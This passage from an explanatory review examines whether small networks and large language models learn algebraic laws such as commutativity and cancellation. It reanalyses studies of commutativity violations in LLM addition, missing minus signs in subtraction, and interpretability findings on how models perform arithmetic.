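If the model has learned laws, it should be able to use them on any operation that obeys those laws. Todd and colleagues tested it on the three groups with eight elements that it had not seen in training: Z_4 × Z_2, Z_2 × Z_2 × Z_2 and the quaternion group Q_8, which is not commutative. They also tested it on three kinds of structure that need not be groups. This is how it did when neither order of the question was in the sequence:

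| Structure | What the operation must satisfy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen group | associativity, an identity and inverses | nearly perfect |
| Semigroup | associativity | good |
| Quasigroup | each element occurs once in every row and column of the table | at most 50% |
| Magma | nothing, except that every pair has a product in the set | near zero |

The failure on magmas reveals little about the model. If a table follows no rule, its other entries give no information about a missing one, so no model could do better than guess.

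Quasigroups are more informative because they obey the cancellation law but need not be associative or have an identity. The model reached 100% accuracy with about 50 facts on quasigroup questions that cancellation alone can answer. Its elimination method therefore works on operations unlike any in its training, as long as cancellation holds.

That makes the 50% on quasigroups in general surprising. In a table with eight elements, 200 random facts would rule out every wrong answer about 99% of the time. The identity rule may be causing the errors. In a large random quasigroup, about 63% of the elements leave at least one element unchanged when they are on the left, and the model could mistake any of them for the identity. The high score on the cancellation questions counts against this explanation, unless those sequences contained fewer facts in which an element is left unchanged. Comparing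 quasigroups with and without these misleading facts would show whether the identity rule is responsible.

The result on semigroups may not show that the model learned associativity, the one law semigroups must obey, because the model did poorly on the test designed for that law. Some semigroup tables are also very easy to complete. If every product in a table is the same element, for example, the operation is associative, but the model can fill in a missing entry by copying any other. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which tables the test used.

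The model has therefore learned two laws that hold in every group, cancellation and the inference from a single fact to the identity. It has also learned a habit of copying swapped answers, which suits the eight commutative groups in the training set but often fails in the other three. Commutativity works as a default that other facts in the sequence can apparently override. The model must still represent order, since the copying head favors an exact repeat over a swapped one. Nor has the model learned commutativity as a law tied to an operator, because the facts contain no operator symbol and the head copies swapped answers in dihedral groups too.

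## Commutativity and subtraction in large language models

The networks discussed so far learned an operation from its table or from a list of products. Large language models instead pick up arithmetic while learning to predict ordinary text, which contains both worked sums and statements of the laws. A model may therefore be able to state that a + b = b + a but not rely on it when adding. In the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory article *Bridging the Gap* (2026), the mathematician Henry Kvinge suggests that a model might know that 3 + 7 equals 7 + 3 but not use this fact to answer a question.

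### Long sums in both orders

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models obey commutativity in practice. They wrote 50,000 sums using numbers below 2⁶⁴ (up to 20 digits), paired each with its swapped version, and prompted the models to think step by step. The 12 models in their main comparison got between 73.8% and 99.8% of the sums right, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring highest.

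Yan and colleagues tested commutativity on seven models from the Llama and Qwen families, asking each question ten times. A pair of sums, A + B and B + A, counts as a violation if the model gets one order right and the other wrong in at least five of the ten attempts. At temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next token, the three smallest models violated commutativity in 15% to 27% of pairs. The researchers conclude that random noise can't explain the violations and that the models have inherent deficiencies in their understanding of addition.

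### How many violations ordinary errors would cause

A model that makes ordinary mistakes would also fail this test. Suppose it answers each question correctly with probability p, and a mistake on A + B makes a mistake on B + A neither more nor less likely. It then gets exactly one of the two right with probability

2p(1 − p).

If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get exactly one of A + B and B + A right in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs, even if it has no special difficulty with swapped numbers. In half of these pairs, 4.75% of the total, A + B is right and B + A is wrong.

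We need both figures because the paper defines violations in two ways. Its main text counts pairs in which either order is wrong, for which the calculation gives 2p(1 − p). The caption to its results table counts only pairs in which A + B is right and B + A is wrong, which gives p(1 − p). At temperature 0.7, tokens are sampled at random from the likely ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Violations, temperature 0 | Violations, temperature 0.7 | p(1 − p) | 2p(1 − p) |
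|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 23.8% | 3.4% | 22.1% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 26.6% | 6.5% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.2% | not run | 10.8% | 21.3% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6% | not run | 9.1% | 19.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | not run | 10.2% | 16.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0% | 14.9% | 7.9% | 14.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1% | not run | 1.6% | 3.8% | 7.6% |

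At temperature 0, the violation rates are within about two percentage points of p(1 − p) and only a little over half of 2p(1 − p). The comparison is rough, partly because the accuracies seem to come from runs at temperature 0.7. Long sums are also harder than short ones, and accounting for this lowers the expected rate for Qwen2.5 7B by roughly a tenth. Under the caption's definition, there may therefore be a small excess of violations, but the models' error rates alone would explain most of them. The violation rates at temperature 0.7 are lower still, although requiring five disagreements out of ten also filters out many isolated errors.

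This doesn't mean the models use the law. If mistakes on A + B and B + A are unrelated, nothing in the model connects the two questions. A model that always put the larger number first before adding would have almost no violations at temperature 0, however badly it added. The results suggest that these models don't use any such method, but they don't show an additional defect that appears only when the numbers are swapped.

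The strictest count, which includes only pairs whose two orders disagreed in all ten attempts, is better evidence that order matters. If both orders of a sum were equally likely to succeed, they would disagree in at most half of the attempts on average, and in all ten for at most one pair in 1,024, or about 49 of the 50,000 pairs. At temperature 0.7, Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 such pairs, Llama 3 70B had 432, Llama 3.1 70B had 253 and Qwen2.5 7B had 151. For some sums, then, these models' success reliably depends on the order of the numbers, although such sums make up only 3.5% of pairs even for Llama 3.3 70B.

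Yan and colleagues were surprised that larger Llama models sometimes had more commutativity violations than smaller ones. Their measure partly explains this, because it counts no violation when a model gets both orders wrong, even if the two answers differ. Llama 3 8B has few violations at temperature 0.7 partly because it is so often wrong. Kvinge and colleagues avoided this problem in small networks by measuring symmetric consistency, which compares the two answers with each other. With their equal-value control, this measure could also show whether swapped sums agree more often than other sums with the same total.

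### Letters instead of digits

Yan and colleagues also replaced the digits 0 to 9 with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so that 1996 + 126 became dcce + dae. The prompt supplied an addition table for the letters, a column-by-column procedure and two worked examples. Accuracy fell sharply:

| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |
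| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 0.6% |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy with letters of 7.5% or less, but several models did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than half of the sums right. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns of digits and have not learned an abstract rule for addition. The results show that the models' skill depends heavily on notation. But adding with letters also requires a model to carry out a long, unfamiliar procedure without error, and it can fail at that for reasons unrelated to addition.

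The letter table also happens to require commutativity. It lists only 55 of the 100 possible sums of two letters, including a + d but not d + a. When a column contains d above a, the model has to swap the letters to find their sum. Both worked examples use only sums in the listed order, so they don't demonstrate this step. Scoring columns in the listed and unlisted orders separately would test the law directly, and familiarity with ordinary sums would help the model little.

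Fine-tuning (additional training on a narrow task) did not give the models a method that works in both notations. Qwen2.5 7B scored 97.2% with digits and 0% with letters after fine-tuning on sums written with digits. A copy fine-tuned on letters scored 30.7% with letters and 0% with digits.

### Subtraction and the missing minus sign

Yan and colleagues found much lower accuracy on subtraction than on addition. Qwen2.5 7B scored 43.9% on subtraction and 83.0% on addition, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.4% and 43.4%. If the subtraction questions also included both orders of every pair, about half of the answers were negative.

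Swapping the numbers in a subtraction changes the sign of the answer but not its size. A model that leaves out the minus sign therefore gives the same answer, |a − b|, for both a − b and b − a, and can get only about half of the questions right.

In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) looked for this error in eight base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They used numbers that each model reads as a single token, 0 to 9 for Gemma 2 and Qwen3 and 0 to 999 for Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Half the questions had positive answers and half had negative ones. The models had to answer with little or no working.

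Qwen3 8B scored almost 100% on addition but only about 57% on subtraction. When asked for a − b, nearly all the models did well if a was larger than b and very badly if it was smaller. Writing the question as −b + a made no difference, so the models have trouble giving negative answers, not handling the order of the numbers.

Jobanputra and colleagues report accuracy on the negative questions both with and without regard to the sign. From these figures we can work out what share of the errors had the right size and lacked only the minus sign:

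| Base model | Correct, no examples | Errors lacking only the sign | Correct, five examples | Errors lacking only the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% | 24% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.7% | 32% | 0% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 28% | 31.5% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.2% | 49% | 1.5% | 91% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.7% | 95% | 19.0% | 99% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 13.7% | 96% | 5.1% | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.4% | 34% | 4.9% | 96% |
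| Qwen3 14B | 64.4% | 22% | 55.1% | 79% |

Without worked examples in the prompt, only the two OLMo models had a missing minus sign account for most of their errors. With five examples, it accounted for at least 79% of every model's errors. The examples evidently helped the models find the size of the answer but did little to help them get the sign right. Ten examples reduced Qwen3 14B's accuracy to 15.1%.

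These models answer as if the order of the numbers didn't matter, but their last layer still encodes whether the answer should be negative. Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes to read the correct sign from that layer, and the probes were right 100% of the time for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B and more than 99% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result is the most convincing. The other two models were tested on single digits, which allow only 90 subtractions of two different numbers, and a probe on a state with thousands of entries could separate almost any two groups of so few questions.

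Instruction-tuned versions of the same models almost always included the minus sign. They scored between 88% and 100% on questions with negative answers, and Gemma 2 27B rose from 2.7% to 100%. Jobanputra and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gave the models practice they had lacked, and they found subtractions with negative answers in OLMo 2's tuning data. But the tuned models could write up to 500 tokens, compared with 20 for the base models, so some of the improvement may come from having room to work out the answer.

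### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how base models answer short questions such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads carry information about the numbers and the operator to the last token, the = sign, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. The researchers found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to get most answers right. *All for One* (2025) also locates the calculation at the last token.

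Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to just one of the numbers, for instance when the first is even. Each neuron has a small effect, and the model answers correctly because many of them raise the right answer's score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind, then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions to which the rule applied, and by less on other questions.

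Such a collection of rules does not guarantee commutativity. A neuron that responds to sums between 150 and 180 responds equally to 70 + 90 and 90 + 70. But a neuron that responds to an even first number is active for 4 + 7 and not for 7 + 4, and the model gives both the same answer only if other neurons compensate for the difference. One would therefore expect the two orders to agree on most sums but not all, as Yan and colleagues found. Nikankin and colleagues already map the activity of individual neurons against both numbers. The map of a neuron unaffected by order would be symmetric across the diagonal, so measuring this symmetry would show how much of the mechanism is commutative.

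For each of the four basic operations, about 45% of the important neurons are important only for that operation, so the model could treat order differently for + and −. This study can't explain missing minus signs because it used only questions whose answers were not negative.

Rules that give wrong answers can still be commutative. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), several language models predict carries by looking only one digit ahead, which causes errors in sums of several numbers. The same limit could affect a sum of two numbers, such as 145 + 155, when a model writes the answer from left to right. The first digit depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, so that depends on the units, which are too far ahead. Swapping the numbers leaves the same digits in each column, so the problem is the same for 155 + 145.

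*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the small model Gemma 2 2B uses different sets of components depending on whether the longer number comes first or second, and concludes that the model does not respect commutativity. Different components could still produce the same answers, so this is stronger evidence about the model's method than about its results.

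### Helices and stages

Kantamneni and Tegmark report a more unified method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that language models represent numbers as points on a helix, which winds around several circles as the numbers increase. By changing the models' internal states, they showed that the helix affects answers in addition and subtraction. They propose that the models add by combining the helices for a and b into the one for a + b, much like the clock method in small networks. The tests covered all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, according to the research institute IAIFI.

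As in the small networks, a model that added purely by rotation would obey commutativity and the identity law automatically. But rotation alone doesn't explain the missing minus sign. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, 3 − 5 gives 8, whereas a model that drops the sign answers 2. To get 2, the model must either compute −2 and then omit the sign or subtract the smaller number from the larger.

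The helix and the bag of heuristics may describe parts of the same mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and they regard wave-like features as only one of many parts. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the AI company Goodfire, describes a more general component in Llama 3.1 8B, a single addition module that works on circular representations and also handles questions such as which month comes six months after August. If one module handles many kinds of question, any symmetry between its two inputs would apply to all of them.

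In longer sums, different kinds of information appear at different depths. Yao Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct and found four stages:

1. Early layers represent the layout of the question, including where the numbers and the operator are.
2. Middle layers represent the sum of each column and whether it carries.
3. Deeper layers represent the digits of the result.
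4. The last layers prepare the next token of the answer.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann) similarly finds that models recognise an arithmetic task early but produce the correct result only in the final layers.

The second stage offers a simple way to obey commutativity. The model initially represents which number came first, but a column with 3 above 4 has the same sum as one with 4 above 3, so the order would no longer matter if later layers used only these sums. For subtraction, the model would have to preserve the order at this stage. The probes show that the column sums are present, but not that later layers rely on them alone. Missing carries or different errors for the two orders would show that later layers also use other information.

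Kvinge, Coda and colleagues, in *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, looked for commutativity in the internal states of language models, using the cosine-similarity test that Kvinge later applied to small networks. Across all their tests, which also covered divisibility and the geometry of numbers, the models often stored a great deal of information about the numbers, but the mathematical structure tended to be local and not robust. This would fit a model that obeys commutativity for most sums without applying it as a general rule.

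### Training on written rules

In an earlier study, *Learning Mathematical Rules with Large Language Models*, Gorceix, Le Chenadec and colleagues (2024) tried to teach the laws explicitly by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on textbook-style exercises with made-up variable names. In one exercise, the model has to apply commutativity to "cat" and "5" in 5 \* cat \* soccer to get cat \* 5 \* soccer. In another, it has to multiply out two brackets using distributivity, the law that a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c.

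The training exercises had three to five variables, with names of one to three tokens. The harder test used six or seven variables, and names of three to five tokens:

| | Commutativity | Distributivity |
|---|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 99% | 97% |
| More variables, same name length | not tested | 70% |
| More variables, longer names | 97.5% | 24% |

The model generalized commutativity to longer, unfamiliar names far better than distributivity, probably due more to the length of the answers than to the laws themselves. To apply commutativity, the model copies the expression and swaps two terms. To multiply out two brackets with seven terms each, it has to write 49 products without missing any or getting a sign wrong. Gorceix and colleagues observed these mistakes in very long expressions when they studied distributivity separately.

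The commutativity exercises test whether a model can rewrite an expression on request, not whether it uses the law when it calculates. They may also teach a false rule for subtraction. Some expressions contain minus signs, and the paper defines the answer as the same expression with its two terms swapped. Read literally, this definition turns cat − dog into dog − cat. It would be correct only if each minus sign moved with its term.

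### Answers without written steps

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested more recent models on addition, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt asked for only the answer, without written steps, to a sum of two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

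The study did not test the same sums in both orders, and there seems to be no published test of this kind on the leading models of 2026. Models that add accurately must rarely violate commutativity. Each wrong answer affects at most one pair, so a model with accuracy p can get exactly one order right in at most 2(1 − p) of pairs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 99.8% with step-by-step prompts, this limit is about 0.4%. A test of newer models would be more informative with long sums and no written steps, because they still make enough mistakes under those conditions to show whether they tend to get both orders of a sum wrong.
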